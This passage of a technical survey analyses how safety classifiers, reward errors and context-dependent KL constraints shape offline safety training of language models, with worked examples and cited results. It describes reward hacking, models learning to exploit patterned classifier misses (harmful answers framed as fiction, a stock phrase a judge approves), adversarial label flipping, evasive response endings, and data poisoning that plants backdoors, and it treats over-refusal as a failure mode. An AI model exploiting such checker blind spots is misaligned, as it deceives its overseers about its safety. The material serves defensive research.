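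Masking has a different weakness, which is that the model still learns from the unmasked words. In their second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors but masked the authors' names. The model then wrote a name in only 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary training, but it still answered 20.8% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2%. If only the most obviously harmful words in dangerous instructions are masked, a model could therefore still learn much of the dangerous knowledge.

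## Relaxing the imitation constraint where a context is flagged

The imitation constraint keeps the trained model's outputs close to text that the reward model can score reliably. But if the behaviour policy usually gives harmful answers to dangerous requests, the constraint also preserves that behaviour. One way to reduce this problem is to loosen the constraint only where a safety classifier flags the context.

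In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reward model's accuracy depends on responses staying close to its training data. They trained a language model against the reward model and used a stronger "gold" model in place of human judges. A response counted as unsupported if it contained a token that would not appear at that point in the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between supported responses but only 58.1% of those between unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses grew during training.

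Their own method, BSPO, gives the lowest possible value to tokens outside the data and doesn't penalise movement within it. A refusal that makes up 10% of the recorded answers could therefore rise to 100% without penalty. That would resolve much of the conflict on dangerous prompts, but the model would have the same freedom on harmless ones. The data also contains needless refusals, so a reward model biased towards refusing could make the model over-refuse.

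### A constraint strength for each context

Let the constraint strength depend on the prompt, so that β(x) takes a low value, β_low, if the classifier flags x and a high value, β_high, if it doesn't. Training then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − E[β(x) · KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_b(·|x))]

where π_b is the behaviour policy. Since β is the same for every response to a given prompt, the KL-penalised optimum keeps its usual form:

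π*(y|x) ∝ π_b(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β(x))

If the classifier outputs a probability of danger, c(x), the constraint strength β can also vary smoothly with it, for example as β(x) = β_high^(1 − c(x)) · β_low^c(x). With β_high = 1 and β_low = 0.25, a borderline prompt with c = 0.5 gets β = 0.5.

A training run could go as follows:

1. Run the safety classifier on every prompt in the dataset and store the result. For conversations, run it on the text so far.
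2. Set β(x) for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune a model to imitate the whole dataset, then freeze it as the estimate of π_b.
4. Train the reward with safety labels, so that safe responses score above harmful ones in flagged contexts.
5. Draw a batch and compute each example's loss with its own β(x), using DPO or advantage weighting.
6. Rescale the losses so that flagged prompts don't count for far more or far less than intended.
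7. Update the model, and track its KL divergence from π_b separately for flagged and unflagged prompts.
8. Repeat steps 5 to 7, and stop when safety or helpfulness on held-out prompts gets worse.

Step 4 is essential because a lower β makes the language model follow the reward more closely. A reward model trained only on comparisons may score the harmful answer higher, and loosening the constraint would then make the language model more harmful.

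### How far a lower β moves the model

Suppose the behaviour policy gives a harmful answer to a flagged prompt 90% of the time and a safe answer 10% of the time. The safe answer's reward is 2 points higher. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the safe answer by exp(2/β):

| β | Odds multiplied by | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 86% | 14% |
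| 0.25 | 2,981 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

At β = 1, the harmful answer is still more likely, even though the reward model correctly scores the safe answer higher. Moving from 10% safe to 100% safe would raise the average reward by 1.8 points, but the KL divergence would be log 10, or about 2.3. With β = 1, the penalty exceeds the gain, so the optimal policy moves only part of the way. With β = 0.25, the penalty is only about 0.58, which is less than the gain.

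*ThinkSafe* (2026) shows that, in general, if a fraction α of the reference policy's responses are acceptable, any policy that gives only acceptable responses has a KL divergence of at least −log α from the reference policy. A policy reaches this minimum by keeping the acceptable responses in their original proportions. The minimum rises slowly as acceptable responses get rarer, from 2.3 at 10% to 4.6 at 1% and 6.9 at 0.1%.

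A response with zero starting probability carries an infinite penalty and can't be reached at any β, because zero times any factor is still zero. Real language models give every response some probability, but the practical problem is similar. If the dataset has no safe response to a prompt, offline training has no safe response to reinforce. Lowering β won't supply one, so someone has to add it to the dataset.

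The same low β would be dangerous on harmless prompts. Suppose the behaviour policy answers a cooking question helpfully 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores the refusal 1 point higher. Refusals rise to 23% with β = 1 and to 86% with β = 0.25. A high β in unflagged contexts limits the damage from such errors.

Step 6 of the training run matters because changing β also changes how much each prompt counts. In DPO, a pair's initial gradient is proportional to β, so a flagged pair with β = 0.25 starts with a quarter of the influence of an unflagged pair with β = 1. This is the reverse of what the developer wants. Dividing each pair's loss by β(x) removes the difference.

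Advantage weighting has the opposite problem. In the 90–10 example with β = 0.25, the weight is about 1,339 for the safe answer and 0.45 for the harmful one. The flagged prompt's examples have an average weight of 134, so a few such prompts could dominate training. Capping weights at 20 would prevent this, but it would lower the safe answer's share from 99.7% to 83%. Dividing each weight by the average for its prompt would also prevent it, and would keep the share at 99.7%.

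Low β also amplifies errors in the estimated advantages. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) derives the effect for normally distributed errors. If the errors have standard deviation s, the variance of an example's weight, divided by the square of its mean, is exp(s²/β²) − 1. For s = 0.5, this ratio is 0.28 at β = 1, 1.7 at β = 0.5 and 54 at β = 0.25. A developer who lowers β in flagged contexts therefore needs more accurate rewards there than elsewhere.

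### The closest tests on language models

No published experiment seems to have trained a language model offline on mixed labels with a constraint that loosens when a classifier flags the prompt. The closest is Beacon, introduced by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*. Beacon applies its KL penalty to harmless prompts and drops it for harmful ones. However, it generates new responses during training, and its prompts are already sorted into harmful and harmless, so there are no classifier errors.

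Beacon builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability p, a group of G responses contains both safe and unsafe ones with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If each response is independently safe with probability p, a group of eight has a 57% chance of containing at least one safe response when p = 0.1, but only an 8% chance when p = 0.01. When all the responses are unsafe and get the same reward, comparing them gives no training signal. In a preliminary experiment, Chen and colleagues found that half of the groups contained only unsafe responses.

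When the reward doesn't favor any response over another, the KL penalty holds the model near its unsafe starting point. Many GRPO set-ups also include an entropy bonus, which rewards variety. Chen and colleagues prove that if the model can reach only equally bad responses, the two terms together produce a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x)^α, where α is the KL weight divided by the sum of the KL and entropy weights. With equal weights, a 70–30 split between two harmful answers becomes about 60–40. Removing the KL penalty would only make the split 50–50. Beacon therefore also trains the model to reproduce a safe reference answer to each harmful prompt.

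The table gives the average share of harmful responses on three sets of harmful prompts, then the share of harmless XSTest prompts refused. ThinkSafe makes a similar split by prompt, training the model on its own filtered answers to harmless prompts and on answers steered towards refusal for harmful ones.

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | ThinkSafe | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8% / 0.8% | 33.0% / 0.8% | 5.8% / 2.8% | 1.9% / 1.2% |
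| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% / 0.4% | 20.0% / 2.0% | 5.6% / 1.2% | 2.1% / 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.9% / 1.2% | 30.8% / 6.4% | 39.2% / 0.4% | 21.5% / 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.0% / 0.4% | 13.0% / 25.6% | 24.9% / 1.6% | 8.2% / 0.4% |

The last row is the most encouraging for a context-dependent constraint. Ordinary GRPO made that model much safer but also made it refuse a quarter of the harmless prompts. Beacon gave fewer harmful responses and hardly any needless refusals. We would expect this if the KL penalty protects behaviour on harmless prompts, but the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty, because Beacon also uses different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, concentrates on the most informative responses, and adds the safe reference answers.

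*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) also treats harmful and harmless prompts differently. It trains the model to refuse harmful prompts even when an adversary disturbs its internal activity, and uses a KL penalty to keep its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's. Several teams combine a strong constraint on harmless prompts with direct safety training on harmful ones, and none relies only on lowering β.

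### Imitating a trusted model in dangerous passages

If the behaviour policy is harmful in flagged contexts, developers can train the model to imitate something else in those contexts. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) describes a version of this called dynamic safety shaping, for cases where a company fine-tunes a safe model on customer-uploaded data, some of it harmful.

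A safety classifier reads each response in chunks and estimates the probability s that the text so far is safe. For each token, the loss is

s · L_imitate + (1 − s) · λ · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here L_imitate is the ordinary loss for predicting the recorded token, π_ref is the original safe model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When s is near 1, the model learns from the customer's data, but when s is near 0, it ignores the recorded token and stays close to π_ref. If a response starts with a refusal, gives harmful instructions and ends with another refusal, training can therefore treat each part differently.

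This method can handle a prompt that has no safe recorded answer, because the trusted model supplies the safe behaviour. In the 90–10 example, if the trusted model answers safely 98% of the time, training pulls the model towards that rate in the flagged passage, whatever the dataset contains. But the trained model also inherits the trusted model's faults there, including any tendency to refuse too much.

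The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a dataset made up entirely of harmful examples. GPT-4o judged the safety of answers to two sets of harmful requests, and the last column gives accuracy on a general knowledge test:

| Training | Safe, HEx-PHI | Safe, AdvBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.9% | 3.3% | 47.2% |
| Strong KL penalty on the first five tokens | 35.8% | 51.5% | 46.5% |
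| Dropping flagged examples | 56.4% | 79.2% | 47.3% |
| Dynamic safety shaping | 72.1% | 89.4% | 47.3% |

The original model scored 90.2% on AdvBench, so dynamic safety shaping preserved nearly all of its safety. Filtering did worse because every example in the dataset was harmful and the filtered model trained only on those the classifier had missed. With a classifier that missed 18% of the examples instead of 3%, the AdvBench score fell by 22.9 points for filtering and 3.8 points for dynamic safety shaping.

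A second test mixed maths problems, harmful examples and trusted safe examples in a 9:1:1 ratio. Dynamic safety shaping scored 97.5% on AdvBench and 35.1% on the maths test GSM8K, while filtering scored 94.2% and 35.6%. The strong penalty on the first five tokens cut the maths score to 8.0%, which is good evidence that a constraint applied regardless of content can stop a model from learning a harmless task.

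Dynamic safety shaping also restored the original model's safety when the researchers trained on harmful data from HH-RLHF. But they trained the model to imitate single responses, so the experiment didn't use preference labels. The main tests also lacked harmless prompts that look dangerous, where inherited over-refusal would show up.

The researchers also give a theoretical guarantee that the harm rate rises by at most √(2ε) + δ, where ε is the trained model's average KL divergence from the trusted model and δ is the classifier's worst miss rate on partial responses. This adds little to Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits the rise to √(ε/2) for any model that close to the trusted one, however developers trained it. The researchers' bound is also very loose, since ε = 0.5 already allows a rise of 100 percentage points.

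### Keeping the constraint and changing the goal

FISOR keeps the model close to the data everywhere but changes its objective. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method for simulated control tasks, such as driving a car to a target without hitting hazards. None of the paper's evidence comes from language models.

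They call a state feasible if some policy could avoid every future violation from there. A car far from a wall is in a feasible state. A car moving too fast to stop before the wall is in an infeasible one. FISOR estimates the worst violation ahead from the recorded data, using an asymmetric loss like ILQL's that leans towards the least hazardous recorded action. It then multiplies the behaviour policy's probability for each action by a weight:

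- In a feasible state, the weight is exp(α₁A_r) if the action keeps the car in feasible states and zero if it doesn't.
- In an infeasible state, the weight is exp(−α₂A_h), so actions that reduce future violations count for more.

A_r is the reward advantage and A_h is the hazard advantage, where a higher A_h means more danger. The constants α₁ and α₂ work like 1/β, so FISOR can also use a different constraint strength in each region.

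A language model can always refuse, so a flagged prompt isn't an infeasible state in this sense. FISOR's first rule would therefore apply, and the harmful answer in the 90–10 example would get a weight of zero. The safe answer would go from 10% to 100% at any α₁. This is the same hard constraint that SafeDPO uses, and it depends on correctly identifying the harmful answer. A closer match for an infeasible state is a partial response that has already given dangerous instructions. From there, the model can at best limit further harm, for example by stopping.

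FISOR was the only one of seven methods whose average cost stayed within the safety limit on all 26 tasks. To see whether the second rule mattered, Zheng and colleagues set the weights in infeasible states to zero, which removes those examples from policy training. With the limit scaled to 1, FISOR's cost on six driving tasks ranged from 0.26 to 0.89. Without the infeasible examples, the cost exceeded the limit on five of the six, ranging from 3.10 to 6.53, because the policy had never learned how to recover from danger. Dropping every flagged conversation from a language dataset could leave a similar gap, though nobody has shown this with FISOR's method.

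### When tightening near danger is right

Keswani and colleagues' FOCAL method, which also comes from simulated control, becomes more cautious as danger approaches. During training, it penalises distance from the recorded action in both safe (feasible) and dangerous (infeasible) states. It also trains the policy to increase reward in feasible states and reduce hazard in infeasible ones. In feasible states, it drops recorded actions that look unsafe, so the policy never imitates them.

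The tightening happens when the trained policy acts. FOCAL produces an action by drawing random numbers and decoding them, and it sets their spread according to V_h, the estimated worst violation ahead:

spread = −V_h, kept between 0.1 and 1

A state with no reachable violation has V_h = −1 and gets the full spread of 1. At V_h = −0.5 the spread is 0.5, and from −0.1 upwards it stays at 0.1. A small spread keeps the sampled actions close to the policy's most typical action. FOCAL then draws several candidate actions, discards those that look unsafe, and picks the one with the highest estimated reward. If all look unsafe, it picks the least hazardous.

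FOCAL's average cost was within the limit on all 26 tasks. Its average reward was higher than FISOR's in two of the three groups of tasks (0.47 against 0.33, and 0.54 against 0.39) and nearly the same in the third. Its costs were closer to the limit, though. On one driving task, its average cost was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10 across three training runs, so at least one run probably exceeded the limit.

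Keswani and colleagues tested the varying spread against three fixed ones on four tasks. The varying spread met the limit on all four and earned at least as much reward as any fixed spread that also met it. When they replaced FOCAL's training updates with advantage weighting in another test, costs fluctuated more and exceeded the limit at several points in training, as the variance calculation would suggest.

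FOCAL tightens near danger and a context-dependent β loosens there, but both can be right because they suit different starting behaviour. Lowering a language model's sampling temperature has a similar effect to FOCAL's smaller spread. At a temperature of 0.5, each response's probability is squared before rescaling. This would raise a 90% rate of safe answers to 98.8%, but it would raise a 90% rate of harmful answers by the same amount.

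Tightening the imitation constraint therefore makes sense when typical behaviour near danger is already safe and unusual actions are the main risk. For example, recorded drivers close to a wall mostly avoided crashing, and the value estimates are least reliable for manoeuvres that nobody tried. FOCAL also removes many of the unsafe actions before it narrows the choice. Loosening the constraint makes sense when the typical recorded answer is harmful and a safe alternative, such as a refusal, is well understood.

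Some language-model methods tighten the constraint for the same reason as FOCAL. A variant in *Two to Tango* uses a KL penalty to preserve the starting model's behaviour on safety-sensitive prompts when nobody has written safe answers. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies its penalty to safety-relevant tokens while the model learns a new task from data that includes some harmful examples. Both start from a model with safety training, so staying close to it preserves refusals.

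Before choosing how tightly to constrain imitation in flagged contexts, a developer can measure how often the policy to be imitated responds safely in them. Kumar and colleagues' judge rated only about 10% of the PKU-SafeRLHF responses safe, so a model trained to imitate those responses needs a loose constraint or a different policy to imitate. A tight constraint is more suitable when the imitated policy is a chat model that already refuses most harmful requests.

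### Evidence on how strong the constraint should be

*Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest test of constraint strength on language models. It found that aligned models are more confident when they refuse than when they give harmful answers. Its method generates several responses to each prompt and rewards the confident ones, without using safety labels. The training prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the constraint strength, β, was the same for every prompt.

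With β = 0.0001, the model resisted 99.7% of attacks, but its score fell by 5.6 points on the reasoning test BBH and 3.7 points on the coding test HumanEval. With β = 0.001, it resisted 99.1% and kept its general abilities. Its general scores were highest at β = 0.005, where it resisted 98.3%. At β = 0.01, the strong constraint limited the gain in safety, and the model resisted 93.6% of attacks.

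These values of β aren't comparable with those in the 90–10 example, because the method rescales rewards within each group of responses. The trade-off still supports varying β by prompt, since a weak constraint on every prompt made the model slightly safer but worse at unrelated skills. However, Shen and colleagues didn't test this. Their reward would also backfire on a model that mostly gives harmful answers, because its most confident response could well be harmful.

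A strong constraint in offline training may not prevent reward hacking in later training. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on general preference data using DPO with β at 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each version further on maths problems, using three smaller reward models to score new responses. They measured reward hacking by how far the reward models' scores exceeded the model's actual accuracy, summed over the run. This total increased with the strength of the offline constraint, from 31.1 at the lowest β to 43.0 at the middle value and 145.8 at the highest.

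This is weak evidence for a general rule. With three settings, the results would be in rising order by chance one time in six. The penalty in the later stage also depended on β, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of offline training. The gap between the reward scores and true accuracy was negative for most of training and reached −3 million in the low-β run, which suggests the measure was unstable.

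The explanation has problems too. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes a model's responses less varied and the model therefore easier to exploit. But the three models had almost the same entropy after DPO, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the derivation in the paper's appendix implies that entropy rises with β. At most, the experiment is a warning against treating a high β as a safety measure in itself.

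Experiments in simulated control provide more evidence that no single strength of imitation constraint suits every dataset. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that adjusts the balance between reward and imitation as it learns. It updates the policy using the current balance, then works out how a change in the balance would have affected the result. Extra penalties discourage sudden jumps in the estimated value or in the distance from the data. On 39 datasets, one group of settings raised the average score by 35% over the baseline method. The balance changes over time but is the same in every state, and the tasks have no safety constraint, so the results don't show that loosening the imitation constraint in dangerous states is safe.

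Mixed data also raises the question of whose behaviour to imitate. *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies control datasets recorded from several policies. If one policy steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, imitating the average means driving into it. The method gives more weight to recorded actions near the current policy's choice, then imitates the weighted geometric median, the point with the smallest total weighted distance to those actions. It scored best on five of nine tasks.

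Averaging is less of a problem for a language model, because it can give separate probabilities to a refusal and a harmful answer. But the geometric median would be a poor target for data that is mostly harmful, because if one action has more than half of the weight, the median is that action. In a flagged context where nine of ten recorded answers are harmful, a method designed to resist outliers could treat the safe answer as the outlier.

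## How safety classifier errors change the trained model

Training can use a safety classifier in four ways: to filter the data, to supply safety labels, to score responses as a reward, or to determine where to loosen the imitation constraint. Classifier errors harm the trained model differently in each case, so a classifier that is good enough for filtering may be a poor source of rewards.

### One mistake in four uses

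Filters and safety labels are applied to each response once, before training, so a mistake affects one example or one pair. A reward determines which responses the model produces more often, so the model can learn to repeat whatever the classifier wrongly approves. A flag only limits how far the model may move from the behaviour policy, while the reward still determines which responses the model favours.

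| Use | False negative (missed harm) | False positive (false alarm) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | A harmful response stays in the data for the model to imitate | The dataset loses a good example |
| Safety label | Training may favour the harmful response | Training may favour the less helpful response or lose a usable pair |
| Reward | The harmful response scores as well as a safe one and becomes more likely | A good answer loses reward, which makes refusal more attractive |
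| Flag | The constraint stays tight and keeps the model close to harmful data | The constraint loosens, which does harm mainly where the reward is also wrong |

A filter's false positives do little harm to the trained model if they are spread evenly across the data, but they do more harm if they remove most of the good examples on one subject.

### How many mistakes to expect

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 responses, of which 5% are harmful, and the classifier has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate:

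| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,500 | 4,750 | 9,250 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 90,250 | 90,750 |

Slightly more than half of the flagged responses are harmless. The classifier still works well as a filter, because removing the flagged responses cuts the harmful share from 5% to 0.55% and loses only 5% of the harmless responses. But if developers used the flagged responses as examples of what to avoid, they would train the model against more harmless responses than harmful ones.

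The same classifier does badly when most of the data is harmful. If 90% of the responses are harmful, roughly the share that Kumar and colleagues found in PKU-SafeRLHF using their judge, the classifier misses 9,000 harmful responses and keeps 9,500 harmless ones. Almost half of the filtered dataset is then harmful.

The error rates in this example are close to those of a good recent classifier. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the classifier's developer, Astroware AI, gives an average false-positive rate of 4.3% and a false-negative rate of 9.5% for the smaller model on seven benchmarks. The model checks only prompts, not responses. The company reviewed the apparent false negatives and concluded that most were labelling errors in the benchmarks, so the actual false-negative rate may be lower.

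Other classifiers make far more mistakes. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested general-purpose language models and dedicated guard models (language models trained as safety classifiers) on about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, half of them harmful. Some of the general-purpose models had these error rates:

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
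| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.7% | 24.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |

All four guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Many of ShieldGemma's misses reflect its narrower policy, which covers only four kinds of harm.

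Small changes to the instructions can also change which mistake a model tends to make. Hu asked each model to choose between option A (flag) and option B (don't flag). Swapping the letters reversed the balance between false alarms and misses in 4 of 12 tests, all with Gemma or OLMo. Developers should therefore measure error rates with the exact prompt they will use in training.

### When the flag is wrong

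In the earlier 90–10 example, the trained model answers 99.7% of flagged dangerous prompts safely (β = 0.25), but only 45% of missed ones (β = 1). With 90% sensitivity, the overall share of safe answers is

0.9 × 99.7% + 0.1 × 45% ≈ 94%

With 70% sensitivity it is 83%, and with the sensitivity Hu measured for Llama Guard 3 it would be about 81%. At 90% sensitivity, the missed prompts produce about 95% of the remaining harmful answers, so lowering β further on flagged prompts would hardly help.

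False flags work differently. For the earlier harmless prompt, which the behaviour policy refuses 10% of the time, the refusal rate after training depends on both the flag and the reward:

| Reward | Not flagged (β = 1) | Wrongly flagged (β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong: refusal scores 1 point higher | 23% | 86% |
| Right: helpful answer scores 1 point higher | 4% | 0.2% |

When the reward is right, a false flag reduces needless refusals because the model follows that reward more closely. A false flag does damage when the reward is also wrong on the same prompt.

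This is likely when one model supplies both. Suppose each is wrong on 5% of harmless prompts. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of them, and the overall refusal rate is 4.9%, the same as with no flags. If the errors fall on the same prompts, the rate rises to 8.0%.

On dangerous prompts, however, shared errors can lead to fewer unsafe answers than independent ones. Suppose the flag and the reward each miss 10% of dangerous prompts, and a reward that misses the danger scores the safe and harmful answers equally. The model then answers 86% of dangerous prompts safely if the misses are independent and 91% if they fall on the same prompts, because fewer prompts have any error. Using separate models therefore protects mainly against over-refusal, and the second model still has to be accurate.

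Different models can also share many of their mistakes. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found that nine leading judge models together carried only about as much information as two independent votes. If every pair of judges were equally correlated, this would imply a correlation of about 0.44.

Developers can use a clean set to measure how often the flag and the reward are wrong on the same items. If each is wrong on 5% of harmless items and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 0.25%. If both are actually wrong on 2%, that is eight times the rate for independent errors.

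### Random errors in the reward

Most research on faulty rewards concerns maths and programming, where a program or another model checks whether an answer is correct. A "false positive" there is a wrong answer that the checker accepts. The equivalent error for a safety classifier is a false negative, a harmful answer that it fails to flag, so "wrongly accepted" and "wrongly rejected" are clearer terms.

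Random errors shrink the reward without changing which answer scores higher on average. If safe responses should earn 1 and harmful ones 0, a safe response earns on average one minus the false-positive rate, and a harmful one earns the false-negative rate. The gap is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is also the denominator in the prevalence correction. For a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 5% false positives, J is 0.85.

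*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models reward noise with these two rates. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, its theory predicts that learning slows in proportion to the drop in J, stops when J is zero, and goes backwards when J is negative.

With an imitation constraint, random errors also change the final model. The optimal policy depends on reward divided by β, so multiplying every reward gap by J has the same effect as raising β to β/J. In the 90–10 example, lowering J from 1 to 0.85 reduces the share of safe answers from 45% to 38% at β = 1, but only from 99.7% to 99.0% at β = 0.25.

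Experiments confirm that models can tolerate a lot of random error. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training a model on programming problems while varying how often wrong answers were accepted and correct ones rejected. The best average test score fell from 0.892 with both error rates at 5% to 0.869 at 30% and 0.781 at 50%.

At a 50% error rate the reward is random, so it can't have taught the model anything about correctness. The score of 0.781 probably reflects what the model could already do, plus some gain from a formatting penalty and from reporting the best checkpoint. Relative to 0.781, training with 30% errors achieved about four fifths of the gain from training with 5% errors. Most of these results come from a single run, and several noisier settings scored above 0.892, so small differences in score mean little.

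Tolerance of reward errors also varies by model. In studies that Gupta and Joshi cover, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a maths test after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, and 75.9% after training with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

### Errors with a pattern

Errors that follow a pattern are much more dangerous, because the model can learn the pattern. Suppose the recorded answers to a dangerous prompt are 80% plainly harmful, 10% harmful but framed as fiction, and 10% safe. The classifier catches every plainly harmful answer and misses every fictional one. Answers that it passes earn a reward of 2, and the others earn 0:

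| Answer | In the data | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 80% | 35% | 0.1% |
| Harmful, framed as fiction | 10% | 32% | 50% |
| Safe | 10% | 32% | 50% |

The classifier misses only 11% of the harmful answers in the data, but after training with β = 0.25, half of the model's answers are harmful, and the classifier misses nearly all of those. If the classifier missed the same 11% at random, 99.3% of the trained model's answers would be safe. Lowering β nearly eliminates the effect of random errors, but it also lets the model shift toward the kinds of harmful answers that the classifier consistently misses.

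In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on decimal arithmetic, adding known faults to a correct checker. Random errors mostly slowed learning. A rule that rejected correct answers written in a common format had the same effect, and the models stopped using that format.

Checker rules that accepted wrong answers did lasting damage to the model's accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker approved every answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model learned to write code with an invented output instead of doing the arithmetic.

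To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured how common each pattern was before training and whether answers with that pattern were usually better or worse than average. Common patterns led to collapse when answers containing them were usually worse. When those answers were usually better, training led to a plateau because the model soon earned full reward whether or not it was right. Rare patterns associated with worse answers mostly disappeared before the model could exploit them.

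The overall error rate was a poor predictor of how well the trained models performed. In one test, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, on either side. When it was changed to accept them on only one side, it wrongly accepted fewer answers, but the trained models got worse, probably because the remaining errors all pushed the models in the same direction.

Using a correct checker every tenth step largely removed the plateau, but preventing collapse required using one every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the pattern that the faulty checker rewarded and learned to combine it with correct answers.

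Real judges have caused similar failures. Gupta and Joshi describe one experiment in which 94% of a model's outputs became a stock opening phrase that the judge wrongly approved. In another, judges with at most 81% accuracy left the trained model worse than it was at the start, while those with at least 92% accuracy improved it. The best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. But higher accuracy on a fixed test doesn't always help much, and one checker that was far more accurate than its rival improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

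These results may not fully apply to offline safety training. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The models also generated new answers during training, potentially exposing new weaknesses in the checker. A model trained on a fixed dataset can't do that, but it can amplify weaknesses already in the data, as in the fiction example.

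A fixed dataset makes these weaknesses easier to find. Developers can collect the classifier's misses from the clean set, group them by style or topic, and count how often each group appears in the full data. A group that appears often deserves attention even if the overall miss rate is low.

Wrongly rejecting good answers may also do more harm in safety training than in arithmetic, where the model still has to find another way to give the right answer. If a safety classifier rejects good medical answers, the model can refuse instead, and the classifier will almost always label a refusal safe. Systematic false alarms could therefore cause lasting over-refusal if the reward measures only safety.

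### Classifiers that get worse

A classifier that works well when developers first test it may work badly later. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied simple toxicity classifiers that take a language model's embeddings as input instead of its text. They added noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update and did not retrain the classifiers.

The area under the ROC curve fell from 85% to 50%. This measure is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8. Monitoring confidence alone would therefore have given little warning.

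The experiment only simulated changes, so it doesn't show how much damage a real update would do. The noise may also be larger than reported. Sahoo and colleagues describe a noise level of 0.02 as a turn of about one degree, but their formula for random noise adds that amount to each of 896 dimensions separately. That would make the noise about 60% as long as the embedding and turn the embedding by about 31 degrees.

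The risk applies mainly to classifiers that read the internal activity of the model being trained, since every training step can change that activity. A separate classifier that reads text doesn't have this problem.

Guard models can refuse fewer harmful prompts after developers fine-tune them, even on harmless data. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. Granite Guardian's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 85% to 0%, and WildGuard's fell from 35% to 5%. Llama Guard 3's rate ended at 15%.

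Hossain and colleagues then added a penalty to keep the internal activity that separates harmful from harmless prompts close to its original state. After fine-tuning with the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts, but Llama Guard 3 refused only 25%.

These refusal rates are weak evidence about how many harmful items the guards would miss. The test had only 20 harmful prompts, so each one counts for five percentage points, and the researchers detected refusals by searching for keywords. Guard models normally output a label such as "unsafe" rather than a refusal, which may be why WildGuard scored only 35% to begin with. Still, a team that adapts a guard model to its own field should test it again on the clean set before using it to label data.

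### Deliberate errors

An attacker can choose which examples are mislabeled, so a low overall error rate offers little protection. Shi and colleagues showed experimentally that reversing a few hundred well-chosen labels can do far more damage than reversing thousands at random.

Attackers can also mislead the classifier without changing the labels. In *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, adding a harmless-sounding ending to every harmful response raised one guard model's miss rate from 3% to 34%. The model trained on the filtered data had a safety score of 14.8%, compared with 79.2% without the added endings. Dynamic safety shaping resisted this attack because it scores each response as it unfolds, so a reassuring ending can't change the scores of the earlier text.

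Some harmful training data contains nothing that a classifier would normally flag. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor once developers add clean, contrasting data. Developers should therefore test models trained on the final mixture as well as checking each data source separately.

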